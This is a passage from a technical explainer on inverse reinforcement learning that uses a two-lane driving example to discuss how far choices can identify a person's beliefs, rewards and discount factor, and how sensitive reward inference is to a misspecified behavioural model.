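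Their other weakness is noise. If the record contained 3 fast trips instead of 6, the estimated gap would be 5.81, and with none it would be infinite. The nested method is less affected by noise in larger problems because it uses the data from every state to estimate the same few parameters. In 2002, Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed a compromise that uses the estimated parameters to recalculate the choice probabilities, estimates the parameters again from those, and repeats both steps. Rawat and Rust report that if this process converges, it gives the same answer as the nested method with less computation.

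### Keeping a probability for every candidate

Both approaches return a single best estimate. A Bayesian method instead starts with a prior probability for each candidate and multiplies it by the likelihood:

P(T_H, R_H | choices) ∝ P(T_H, R_H) × Πₜ π_H(aₜ | sₜ; T_H, R_H).

The more randomly the AI assumes people choose, the less it can learn from each choice. Suppose it knows the driver's rewards and thinks it equally likely that the driver believes the chance of an accident is 0.10 or 0.01. After one trip in the slow lane, the probability of the mistaken belief rises to 0.96 if the AI assumes a temperature of 1, but only to 0.68 if it assumes a temperature of 5.

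The posterior also shows uncertainty that no amount of data would remove, which a single best estimate would hide. The candidates with accident rewards of −81 and −900 have equal likelihoods, so the AI's odds between them stay the same as in the prior.

The drawback of Bayesian IRL is the amount of computation it needs. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments, while maximum causal entropy methods had scaled to simulated robots. Wei and colleagues also work with simulated robots, but they compute only the most probable candidate. They do consider an approximate posterior feasible.

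### Why researchers use the assumption, and a large application

The assumption of optimal behaviour links choices to values with few extra parameters and also yields predictions for new conditions. If the driver learned that the true accident chance is 0.01, the model with a reward of −81 predicts that they would take the fast lane on about 96 per cent of trips, whereas a prediction from the old frequencies alone would be 0.6 per cent.

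*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a route-preference model that is the largest published real-world application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of. The states are about 200 million road segments, and the actions are turns from one segment to the next. The reward function has 360 million parameters, and training it took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

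The 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality reported in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) is a relative increase in the share of trips whose route exactly matches the suggested one. For driving worldwide, that share rose from 42.8 per cent, with predicted travel times and hand-tuned penalties, to 49.6 per cent. This is a substantial gain for such a strict test, though about half of the trips still followed a different route.

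The team also compared behavioural models on driving in nine metropolitan areas. A method that plans only the best route matched at most 48.5 per cent of trips, and maximum entropy matched up to 50.1 per cent. The best result, 50.3 per cent, came from a model in which travellers weigh all options over the next 10 steps and assume the best route after that. Allowing for randomness improved the predictions, but its exact form made little difference.

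A model can predict choices well even when its learned rewards do not match people's preferences. In Nottingham, Google's map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model fitted their behaviour by giving that segment a large positive reward. This reward corrected an error in the map and does not show that drivers liked the road. Drivers' own errors can also affect the estimates. The model has no separate T_H for what drivers expect of a road, so if many of them wrongly believe that a road is slow, their avoidance of it will lower its estimated reward as if they disliked it.

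## What choices cannot reveal about beliefs and preferences

The accident rewards of −81 and −900 fit the driver's choices equally well, however many trips the AI sees. Economists call a parameter identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. To find out which parameters choices identify, we can assume that the AI knows exactly how often the person takes each action in every state, and that its behavioural model is correct. If a parameter is still ambiguous under these assumptions, no method that uses choices alone can determine it. Even more would be ambiguous if the AI didn't know how the person plans.

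### Rewards when the beliefs are known

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of someone who moves from A to B. Even an AI that knows T_H and the discount factor cannot tell whether that person likes B or just dislikes A.

Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999, produces ambiguities of this kind. It gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward function to

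R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For example, suppose the driver picks a lane at every step of a long journey, with a discount factor of 0.9. Let the potential be 5 in the fast lane and 0 in the slow lane. The new reward function adds 4.5 for entering the fast lane, subtracts 0.5 for each further step there, and subtracts 5 for leaving. If the driver enters, stays for one more step and leaves, the discounted extra rewards add up to 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.81 × 5 = 0. They also add up to 0 if the driver enters and never leaves, even though the new function looks like that of someone who loves moving into the fast lane.

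Kang gives a short proof that potential shaping never changes a choice probability. Suppose the new values are the old ones minus the potential, so that V′(s) = V_H(s) − Φ(s). The new action values are then

Σₛ′ T_H(s′ | s, a) [ R_H(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V_H(s′) − Φ(s′)) ] = Q_H(s, a) − Φ(s).

The value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the soft value of the state also falls by Φ(s), as assumed. The Boltzmann formula depends only on the differences between action values in the same state, and these haven't changed.

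Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a second change, S′-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible next states of an action but leaves the expected reward of every action the same under the given dynamics. In the one-step version of the road example, a driver who believes that the accident chance is 0.10 could have any of these rewards in the fast lane:

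| Reward for a safe arrival | Reward for an accident | Expected reward at 0.10 | Expected reward at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −81 | 0.9 | 9.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Three drivers all take the slow lane on 99.4 per cent of trips, but the first dreads accidents, the second doesn't mind them, and the third would like to have one. If a person thinks a next state is impossible, S′-redistribution can give that state any reward without changing the person's choices.

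Skalse and Abate prove that, for a Boltzmann-rational person whose temperature is known, two reward functions lead to the same choice probabilities exactly when some combination of potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. They prove the same for a person who follows maximum causal entropy.

A person who never makes mistakes reveals less about their preferences. If the driver believed the chance of an accident was 0.10 and always took the slow lane, any accident reward below −30 would fit, because the fast lane would then be worth less than the slow lane's 6. The driver's 6 fast trips in every 1,000 narrow this range to −81, if the AI knows the other rewards. Skalse and Abate show that, in all but the simplest problems, strictly optimal behaviour does not always determine how the person ranks suboptimal policies.

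### Which ambiguities are harmless

As long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, an AI can use any reward function that fits a Boltzmann-rational person's choices. Skalse and Abate show that all these functions rank every policy in the same order.

An AI that corrects someone's mistaken beliefs is in a different position. It learns the reward function from choices made under T_H and then plans with T_A. Whether an ambiguity does any harm depends on what has changed:

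| Change to the reward function | Same dynamics and discount factor | New dynamics only | New discount factor only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | harmless | harmless | can change the best action |
| S′-redistribution | harmless | can change the best action | harmless |

The three drivers above show why new dynamics are a problem. At an accident chance of 0.01, the fast lane is worth 9.09 to the first driver but less than 1 to the other two, so the first should take the fast lane and the others should stay in the slow one. An AI that knew all about the drivers' choices and beliefs would still not know which driver it was helping.

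Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the dynamics, however small, removes the guarantee. On their measure of distance, the reward functions that fit the choices then include pairs that are as far apart as possible, or arbitrarily close to it. At the greatest distance, two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders.

For example, suppose the accident chance falls only from 0.10 to 0.099. A driver with a reward of 600 for a safe arrival in the fast lane and −5,391 for an accident also values that lane at 0.9 when the chance is 0.10. At 0.099, the lane is worth about 6.9, and the driver should change lanes. These rewards are hard to believe, since they make a safe trip in the fast lane worth 100 times as much as one in the slow lane. The theorem allows every possible reward function, so an AI with a rough idea of how large the rewards are can do better than this worst case.

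The extra rewards from potential shaping no longer cancel when the discount factor changes. If the AI plans with 0.8 instead of the driver's 0.9, entering the fast lane and staying there forever earns an extra discounted reward of 4.5 − 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. This error grows without limit as the potential increases.

### The discount factor and the reference action

Choices don't identify the discount factor either, as Rust proved in 1994. Suppose someone must decide whether to do an unpleasant exercise that brings a reward of 10 at the next step. If the exercise has an immediate reward of −5 and the discount factor is 0.9, doing it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. It is also worth 4 if the immediate reward is −2 and the discount factor is 0.6. A person who ignored the future would make the same choices if they enjoyed the exercise enough to give it an immediate reward of 4.

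Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that choices leave three things undetermined in the economists' version of the model: the discount factor, the distribution of the influences that the observer cannot see, and the current and future rewards of one reference action. Once a researcher fixes all three, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the choices, but fixing them differently gives another set that fits just as well. They also cite a result by Charles Manski that any model of a person who plans ahead has an equivalent in which the person ignores the future, as in the exercise example.

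The distribution of the unseen influences matters less in the road example. The Gumbel distribution gives a gap of 5.1 between the lanes and an accident reward of −81. A normal distribution with the same spread would give a gap of about 4.55 and an accident reward of about −76.

Researchers often set the rewards of the reference action to zero. In the bus study, that action could be replacing the engine, whose price is known. Kang calls this step a normalisation because it doesn't limit which choices the model can describe. But Abbring and Daljord (2019) point out in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that predictions for changed conditions generally depend on the rewards given to the reference action. Setting these rewards amounts to choosing a potential for every state. When the reward depends only on the state and action, it includes that potential as an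 average over next states under the old dynamics, and the average is wrong once the dynamics change.

Abbring and Daljord report that researchers usually pick a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95. They could instead look for something that changes an action's future consequences without changing its immediate reward. For example, the price at which students expect to resell a textbook does not affect how useful it is to them this term. If the exercise's benefit rose from 10 to 20, and the AI knew this, the value of doing it would rise by 9 for the person with a discount factor of 0.9 and by 6 for the person with 0.6, and their choices would then differ.

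Magnac and Thesmar prove that a restriction of this general kind can identify the discount factor. Their restriction concerns the difference in value between two whole sequences of choices, and Abbring and Daljord consider it hard to check in practice. Applied studies usually assume only that the immediate reward stays the same. Abbring and Daljord show that this weaker assumption narrows the discount factor to a set that sometimes contains more than one value. It gives a single value when an action ends the problem or resets it, as replacing a bus engine does.

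### When the beliefs are unknown too

Magnac and Thesmar assume rational expectations, which they describe as "quite a strong assumption". Without it, the AI has far more to find out.

In a problem with 10 states and 4 actions, the choice frequencies provide 30 independent numbers, three for each state, because the four frequencies in a state add up to one. A reward function R(s, a) has 40 numbers, so even if the human's beliefs are known, the choices leave 10 degrees of freedom in the reward, one potential for each state. If the beliefs are unknown, the believed dynamics add 9 free probabilities for each of the 40 state-action pairs, or 360 in all. The AI then has to estimate 400 unknowns from the same 30 numbers.

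The count alone doesn't show how little the choices rule out. For that, suppose the reward depends only on the next state, and that at least two states have different rewards. Let r⁺ be the highest reward and r⁻ the lowest. Now take any deterministic policy, however foolish it looks, and suppose the person believes the following:

- in every state, the action that the policy picks leads for certain to a state with reward r⁺;
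- every other action leads for certain to a state with reward r⁻.

Someone who follows the policy then expects r⁺ at every step, for a total of r⁺ / (1 − γ), which is the most any policy could bring under any dynamics. A person who deviates even once gets r⁻ at that step and at most r⁺ at every later step, a loss of at least r⁺ − r⁻ as valued at the time of the deviation. The policy is therefore the only optimal one.

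So if beliefs can be anything, the AI cannot infer from strictly optimal behaviour which of these reward functions the person has. For example, someone who drives away from their office every morning may want to get to work and believe they are driving towards it. Few people hold such beliefs, but choices alone don't rule them out, so the AI needs an assumption about beliefs that does.

The same is true in the other direction. Shehab and colleagues give a formula, which they credit to earlier work, for every reward function that fits a given set of choice probabilities. With a temperature of 1 and an unchanging reward function, it becomes

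R_H(s, a) = log π_H(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ T_H(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

For any value function V, the formula gives a matching reward function. If V is zero everywhere, the last two terms disappear, along with T_H and γ. The remaining reward function, log π_H(a | s), therefore fits the choices under every belief and every discount factor. For the driver, it gives −0.006 for the slow lane and −5.106 for the fast lane, whatever happens on the way. A driver with this reward function dislikes being in the fast lane itself, and could believe anything about accidents.

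### The equal-choice curve in the road example

The road example has only two unknowns if the AI already knows that a safe arrival is worth 10 in the fast lane and 6 in the slow one. Let p be the accident chance that the driver believes and c the cost of an accident, so that the accident reward is −c. The choice frequencies show that the fast lane is worth 0.9 to the driver, which gives

(1 − p) × 10 − p × c = 0.9, or c = 9.1/p − 10.

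Every pair on this curve leads to identical choices. The table shows what the fast lane would be worth to each driver at the true accident chance of 0.01:

| Believed accident chance | Accident cost | Value of the fast lane at the true chance | Better lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.2 | 9.82 | fast |
| 0.10 | 81 | 9.09 | fast |
| 0.05 | 172 | 8.18 | fast |
| 0.02 | 445 | 5.45 | slow |
| 0.01 | 900 | 0.90 | slow |
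| 0.005 | 1,810 | −8.20 | slow |

The driver with p = 0.10 and c = 81 overestimates the risk of an accident, so the AI should take the fast lane. The driver with p = 0.01 and c = 900 is right about the risk but dreads accidents, so the AI should stay in the slow lane. The first driver loses 3.09 per trip if the AI mistakes them for the second, and the second driver loses 5.1 per trip if the AI makes the opposite mistake.

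Which lane is better depends on whether the accident cost is above or below 390, which corresponds to a believed chance of about 0.023. An AI therefore only needs to know which side of this point on the curve the driver is on, but the driver's choices can't show even that.

Economists have long known about this problem. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, notes that observed choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations, so researchers commonly assume particular expectations. He recommends measuring them instead. In the road example, assuming rational expectations would select the pair with p = 0.01, and the AI would keep both drivers in the slow lane.

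Some predictions are the same wherever the driver is on the curve. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, stress that the effects of some changes in conditions can be determined even when the model is unidentified. For example, if a toll lowers the slow lane's value by 1, the gap between the lanes shrinks from 5.1 to 4.1 for every pair on the curve. The AI can therefore predict that the driver will use the slow lane on 98.4 per cent of trips, without knowing p or c.

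It could not do the same for a safer car that halved the cost of an accident. The fast lane would then be worth 4.95 to the driver with p = 0.10 and 5.4 to the driver with p = 0.01. The first would take the slow lane on 74 per cent of trips and the second on 65 per cent. Their choices would differ far more if both learned the true accident chance, because the first would nearly always take the fast lane while the second would carry on as before.

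### How far behaviour reveals a world model

Observers of AI systems have a similar problem. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer about an AI system's world model from its behaviour. Their observer has two advantages that an AI watching a driver lacks. It sees the utility of each outcome, and it can assume that the system is right about the effects of its own decisions in the environment where it acts. They call the second condition grounding and consider it reasonable for a system trained by trial and error in that environment.

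Behaviour still only partly determines the world model. In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects whether a patient recovers. The first treatment works for 60 per cent of patients and the second for 40 per cent. Suppose the patients also take another drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a level that only 40 per cent of them had before. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit everything observed so far but give different predictions for this case. In one, the first treatment would work for 80 per cent of patients and the second for 20 per cent. In the other, the first would work for 40 per cent and the second for 80 per cent, so the system would switch to the second treatment.

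The two models can disagree because nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent of patients would do at the new blood pressure. From the data, the observer can conclude only that the system expects the first treatment's success rate to be between 40 percentage points lower and 80 points higher than the second's. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision after this type of change. The condition is easier to meet if the new value was already common before the change. If the system knows that something has changed, but the change could be of any kind, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

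Some of the system's beliefs are even harder to infer, such as whether it thinks a patient would have done better as a member of a different group, a common test of fairness. Bellot and colleagues prove that a belief in perfectly equal treatment is consistent with any behaviour.

They also consider a system that pursues a goal other than the utility the observer sees. Suppose that at least 90 per cent of the patients who count as healthy by the observed measure also count as healthy by the system's own. The range for the first treatment's advantage then widens to between −64 and 82 percentage points. With no known link between the two measures, the range is −100 to 100, and the observer can learn nothing from the behaviour about what the system will do in the new situation.

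## The error from assuming that the human's beliefs are correct

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods avoid the ambiguity between beliefs and rewards by assuming that T_H equals the true dynamics. If the person is mistaken, these methods attribute the mistake's effect on the person's choices to the reward function. An AI that assumes the driver knows the true accident chance of 0.01 therefore infers an accident reward of −900 instead of −81.

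The size of the error follows from the equal-choice curve, on which the believed accident chance times the difference in reward between a safe arrival and an accident always equals 9.1. If the driver believes the chance is p and the AI assumes it is q, the AI infers a difference p/q times the true one. If p is 0.10 and q is 0.01, a difference of 91 becomes 910. If the AI assumed 0.09 instead, it would infer an accident reward of about −91, which is close to the true value.

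The error can also go the other way. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 0.10 and the driver believes it is 0.01. The driver mostly takes the fast lane, so an AI that assumes correct beliefs infers an accident reward of 0.9 and would conclude that the driver doesn't mind accidents.

More data will not expose the mistake, because some reward function fits the driver's choices perfectly whatever dynamics the AI assumes.

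On the original road, an AI that uses the accident reward of −900 with the true accident chance will stay in the slow lane, just as the driver does. It can do worse on other roads. Suppose the fast lane of a second road has an accident chance of 0.02, and the driver knows this. The fast lane is worth 8.18 to the driver, who would rightly take it. The AI values it at −8.2 and chooses the slow lane. The mistake about the first road therefore causes a bad decision on a road that the driver understands.

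### Behavioural models as maps from rewards to policies

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies such errors in general. It treats a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The dynamics, discount factor and temperature are part of this function, so a Boltzmann-rational model with an accident chance of 0.10 is a different behavioural model from one with a chance of 0.01.

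Let g be the process that produces the person's choices from their reward function R_H, and let f be the behavioural model that the AI assumes. The AI sees the policy g(R_H) and looks for a reward function R̂ with f(R̂) = g(R_H). The model f is misspecified if it differs from g, and it is robust to this misspecification if R̂ is always close enough to R_H.

The 2023 paper defines "close enough" in two ways. Under the stricter definition, R̂ and R_H must rank all policies in the same order, and the Boltzmann-rational model is robust only to a wrong temperature. Under the looser one, the two reward functions only need to have the same optimal policies. The model is then robust to any pattern of mistakes, as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often, and the AI has the right dynamics and discount factor. A model of strict optimality is not robust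 to any misspecification under either definition.

These definitions treat a slightly wrong ranking of policies and a completely reversed one as equally bad. To distinguish them, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between reward functions. Euclidean distance would be misleading, because doubling every reward can move a reward function a long way without changing how it ranks policies. Two functions with tiny rewards of opposite signs would also count as close together, even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

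They use a distance called a STARC metric instead, which takes three steps to calculate:

1. For each reward function, consider every version that potential shaping and S'-redistribution can produce, and take the one with the smallest Euclidean length. This removes changes that don't affect the ranking.
2. Divide the result by its length, so that the scale of the rewards doesn't matter.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

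The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that values all policies equally is 0.5 away from every function that does not. A small distance guarantees that optimising one function instead of the other loses only a small share of the difference between the best and worst policies.

The distance between two reward functions depends on the dynamics used to compare them. In the road example, policies differ only in how often they choose the fast lane. At an accident chance of 0.01, the driver's reward function favours the fast lane and the AI's favours the slow one, so the distance between them is 1. At 0.10, both favour the slow lane, so the distance is 0.

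### Arbitrarily small differences in dynamics

Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model "ε-robust" if the distance between the inferred and the true reward function can never exceed ε, including when the model is correct. They prove that if the dynamics the AI attributes to the person differ at all from T_H, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The result covers every model whose predictions do not change under S'-redistribution, including strict optimality, Boltzmann-rationality and maximum causal entropy.

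The proof uses a pair of opposite reward functions. If we judge the result under dynamics T that differ from T_H, there is a reward function R† that gives every action an expected reward of zero under T_H, but not under T. A person with R† and a person with −R† would behave identically, but under T these functions rank policies in opposite orders and are at a distance of 1. Any reward function the AI infers from this behaviour is therefore at least 0.5 away from one of them. If T equals T_H, then T must differ from the dynamics that the AI assumes. In that case, the AI's behavioural model cannot distinguish the two members of such a pair, so it fails the requirement for a correct model.

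In the road example, R† adds 1 to the reward for a safe arrival in the fast lane and subtracts 9 from the reward for an accident. If we add x times R† to the driver's reward function, the value of the fast lane at an accident chance of p changes by

(1 − p)x − 9px = (1 − 10p)x.

The change is zero for a driver who believes the chance is 0.10. It is −0.001x at 0.1001 and 0.9x at 0.01.

| x | Reward for a safe arrival | Reward for an accident | Value at 0.10 | Value at 0.1001 | Value at 0.01 |
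|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −81 | 0.9 | 0.891 | 9.09 |
| 10 | 20 | −171 | 0.9 | 0.881 | 18.09 |
| −10 | 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.901 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 10,010 | −90,081 | 0.9 | −9.109 | 9,009 |
| −10,000 | −9,990 | 89,919 | 0.9 | 10.891 | −8,991 |

Suppose the true chance is 0.1001 and the AI assumes that each driver knows this. All five drivers believe 0.10 and take the slow lane equally often, so the AI concludes that the slow lane is better for all of them. But for the driver in the last row, the difference of 0.0001 raises the fast lane's value by 10, which is more than the gap of 5.1 between the lanes, so that driver should take the fast lane.

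A large difference in beliefs can reverse a ranking even with ordinary rewards. Skalse and Abate describe a person on a grid who believes that the ground is slippery, so that a step to the right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these moves, and another might give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. The person expects a reward of 1 from the step under either function. If the ground isn't slippery, the step always goes straight, which earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

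### The discount factor and the temperature

The same result holds for the discount factor, as long as the person's actions affect what happens next in at least one state. The extra rewards from potential shaping cancel only at the person's own discount factor. If that is 0.9 and a stop on the way to a destination has a potential of 1,000, using 0.89 instead makes the stop worth 10 more. Skalse and Abate call the result surprising because researchers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

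Assuming the wrong temperature does not cause this harm. If the driver's temperature is 1 and the AI assumes 10, it infers a gap of 51 between the lanes instead of 5.1. As long as all the rewards are unknown, the AI can fit the driver's choices by multiplying every reward by 10, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged under any dynamics.

However, the guarantee covers only the dynamics that the person believes in. It can fail when an AI corrects the person's beliefs after fixing some rewards in advance. Suppose the AI knows that the driver believes the chance of an accident in the fast lane is 0.10, and that a safe arrival is worth 10 in the fast lane and 6 in the slow one. To get a gap of 51 between the values of the two lanes, the AI has to infer an accident reward of −540. This still ranks the lanes correctly at 0.10, but at the true chance of 0.01 it makes the fast lane worth 4.5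 instead of 9.09, so the AI wrongly chooses the slow lane.

### What limits on the rewards change

The driver in the last row of the table wants to crash. An AI could rule out such drivers by limiting how large the rewards can be. Suppose it knows that the slow lane is worth 6 and that every outcome is worth between −100 and 100. The fast lane must still be worth 0.9 when the accident chance is 0.10, so the rewards for a safe arrival and an accident can differ by at most about 112. The fast lane could then become the better one only if the accident chance changed by more than 0.045. With a limit of 1,000, a change of about 0.0046 could be enough. The driver's actual error is 0.09, about twice the larger margin, so the limit protects the AI from small errors but not from this one.

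The theorem still holds when the rewards are limited, because the STARC distance ignores their scale. For example, R† alone gives 1 for a safe arrival, −9 for an accident and 0 for the slow lane. If the chance of an accident is 0.1001, the fast lane is worth −0.001 under R† and 0.001 under −R†. These reward functions are at the maximum distance from each other, but choosing the wrong lane would lose only 0.001 per trip. The distance is large because it compares a loss with the difference between the best and worst policies, which is also 0.001 here. The theorem rules out a guarantee about the ranking of policies, but an AI that knows the limit on the rewards can still limit its actual loss when the error in beliefs is small.

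In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate note that for every true reward function, a very different one fits the same behaviour. Even if a driver's rewards are ordinary, the AI could therefore infer one of the extreme functions in the table. To prevent this, it has to exclude those functions from the candidates it considers.

Restricting the candidate reward functions can remove the problem. The 2023 paper gives the example of functions that reward only a single transition. With nothing to trade off against that one reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so a wrong discount factor may do no harm. But the AI has to be sure that the person's true reward function is among the candidates. If the candidates covered only time and safety, and a driver also cared about scenery, the restriction would produce a new error.

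With limited data, the AI can only approximate the person's policy, and small errors in that approximation can matter too. Skalse and Abate prove that for any behavioural model in which small changes to the rewards cause small changes in behaviour, an arbitrarily small error in the policy can reverse the inferred ranking. This can happen when the person is almost indifferent between two actions. If they choose one 50.01 per cent of the time, a slight error can make the other look better. Setting a minimum size for the reward function does not help, because potential shaping can make the function larger without making the person less indifferent.

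### Conditions under which the error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They quantify the error in a behavioural model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and ask whether this divergence limits the error in the inferred reward.

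Hong and colleagues first show that when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, they can always construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones. They do this by changing the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. They consider this construction too contrived to be likely in practice.

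They then add a condition called strong log-concavity. It concerns the logarithm of an action's probability as a function of the reward parameters θ. This function must curve downwards everywhere, by at least some constant amount c. The condition has to hold for both the person's actual policy and the AI's model of it. If it does, and θ̂ stands for the inferred parameters, then

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence between the person's policy and the model).

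The average is over the states that the person visits, so the model can be wrong elsewhere without affecting the bound.

For mistaken beliefs, they also show that the KL divergence is at most 2|A|R_max/(1 − γ)² times the largest difference between T_H and the assumed dynamics, where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. With two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 400 R_max. Accident chances of 0.10 and 0.1001 differ by 0.0002 on this measure, because the probabilities of both outcomes change by 0.0001. If rewards are no larger than 1, the KL divergence is at most 0.08. With rewards of about 90,000, as in the last two rows of the table, the limit is about 7,200, which is too high to be useful.

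The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one set of reward parameters fits the person's behaviour best, which rules out pairs like R† and −R†. They say they treat identifiability as a separate question. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and that the Euclidean distance between parameters is a poor guide to how two reward functions rank policies. They also call log-concavity "a rather opaque condition" and criticise Hong and colleagues for not establishing whether it usually holds.

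Hong and colleagues give an intuitive reason to expect the condition to hold. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should not make them switch to vanilla. But they also present a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, and they warn that anyone who relied on the bound in such a case could get a very bad inference without knowing it.

Even when the condition holds, the bound can be too loose to help. In the road example, the condition holds if only the accident reward is unknown and its possible values have a lower limit. But a driver who almost never takes the fast lane reveals very little about how bad an accident would be. If the accident reward could be as low as −900, c is about 10⁻⁴⁰, and the bound allows almost any error.

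### Evidence from experiments

Hong and colleagues tested whether a better model gives a better reward estimate in practice. In their first experiments, a simulated person crosses a grid to reach a goal whose reward the AI doesn't know. The person can also stop at a waypoint worth 1, and has to avoid lava. Each move has a 30 per cent chance of going in the wrong direction, but the person believes the chance is lower and so heads for the goal too readily. The AI assumes the person's beliefs are correct. As the person's error grew, so did the error in the inferred reward, but less than proportionally to the KL divergence.

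The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The AI had to infer the pad's position. The pattern was similar when the simulated player had false beliefs about the engines' power.

The team also recorded 10 people playing the game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the AI a series of models of the player, ranging from a nearly optimal one to the imitation policy. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model got closer to the imitation policy.

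This is encouraging, but the AI had to infer only one number in each task, so it could not make the trade-offs between outcomes that cause the large errors in Skalse and Abate's theorems. An AI that has to learn what a person thinks of many outcomes would have much more room for error.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that using the wrong behavioural model can greatly reduce an AI's accuracy. They simulated people with various kinds of irrationality in randomly generated MDPs and in a driving task. The AI's accuracy varied somewhat between kinds of irrationality when it knew which kind a person had, but it fell by much more than this variation when the AI assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational.

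One example is a person on a grid who looks at most four steps ahead. The person goes to a nearby reward because a second one is too far away for them to take into account. An AI that assumes the person considered both will conclude that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the other.

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano et al., 2021) proposes an algorithm meant to reduce the effect of wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate cite it as an example of the more robust methods the field needs. But no algorithm can distinguish a person with R† from one with −R† by their choices alone, so a robust method can limit the error only if it also has other information about the person's rewards or beliefs.

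## Estimating beliefs and preferences together from choices

An AI can try to estimate T_H and R_H together instead of assuming that the driver's beliefs are correct. Many pairs fit the same choices, so the estimate depends on the assumption used to choose among them. Researchers have assumed that the person's beliefs are correct, that they are probably almost correct, or that the person's beliefs and preferences stay the same while their situation changes.

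### One gradient for rewards and dynamics

Herman and colleagues' method needs demonstrations, a list of features that the reward might depend on, and a model of the transition probabilities with adjustable parameters, but not a simulator. It starts with a rough estimate of the dynamics from the recorded transitions. It then runs the same kind of loop as Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, adjusting the reward and the dynamics together by a small step in each round.

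With a temperature of 1, the effect of any parameter θ on the probability of a recorded action is

∂ log π_H(a | s)/∂θ = ∂Q_H(s, a)/∂θ − Σₐ′ π_H(a′ | s) ∂Q_H(s, a′)/∂θ.

The method therefore raises a parameter if doing so would increase the value of the action the person chose more than that of the average action. Changing a belief parameter moves probability from one possible next state to another, so it has a large effect where those states differ greatly in value.

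In the road example, the parameters are the believed accident chance and the accident cost. While the model predicts too many fast trips, raising either one improves the fit. Once the prediction matches the record, both stop changing, at values that depend on where they started. From a chance of 0.01 and a cost of 81, small steps lead to 0.10 and 81. From 0.01 and 400, they lead to 0.022 and 400. The cost hardly moves because changing the chance affects the value of the fast lane much more than changing the cost by the same amount. At the true accident chance, the fast lane is better if the cost is 81, but the slow lane is better if it is 400. The result also depends on the units. If the AI measured the chance in per cent and the cost in thousands, the first starting point would lead to about 0.012 and 725.

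Herman and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by simulating people who knew the true dynamics, and by assuming this knowledge in the estimation. Recorded outcomes and choices were therefore both evidence about the same transition probabilities. Their equations also allow the believed and true dynamics to differ.

The task was to cross a grid based on a satellite image. A move succeeded 80 per cent of the time on open ground but only 30 per cent of the time in forest, so it was often better to go round the forest than through it. The method estimated 45 transition parameters and two reward weights. It predicted new demonstrations better than two earlier methods that estimated the dynamics from the recorded transitions alone, and it needed far fewer demonstrations to do well. Its estimates of the dynamics were also more accurate, and it still did better than the earlier methods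 when the researchers applied the learned reward and dynamics to a second map.

The improvement came from using choices as extra data about the world. If an expert takes a long way round a forest, the detour suggests that moving through the forest is unreliable, even if nobody has been recorded trying it. An AI can sensibly infer this from a forester who knows the ground better than it does. The same kind of inference would be a mistake with the driver, who avoids the fast lane because of a false belief. The experiments therefore support the method as a way to learn from less data, but they don't show whether it can detect a person's errors.

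### A prior on the accuracy of beliefs

Wei and colleagues explain that an estimator free to adjust both the reward and the believed dynamics can make the recorded actions more probable in two ways. It can raise the reward along the path the person took, or it can change the believed dynamics so that the person's actions seem to lead to better states. The likelihood therefore can't be used to tell a truly high reward from false optimism.

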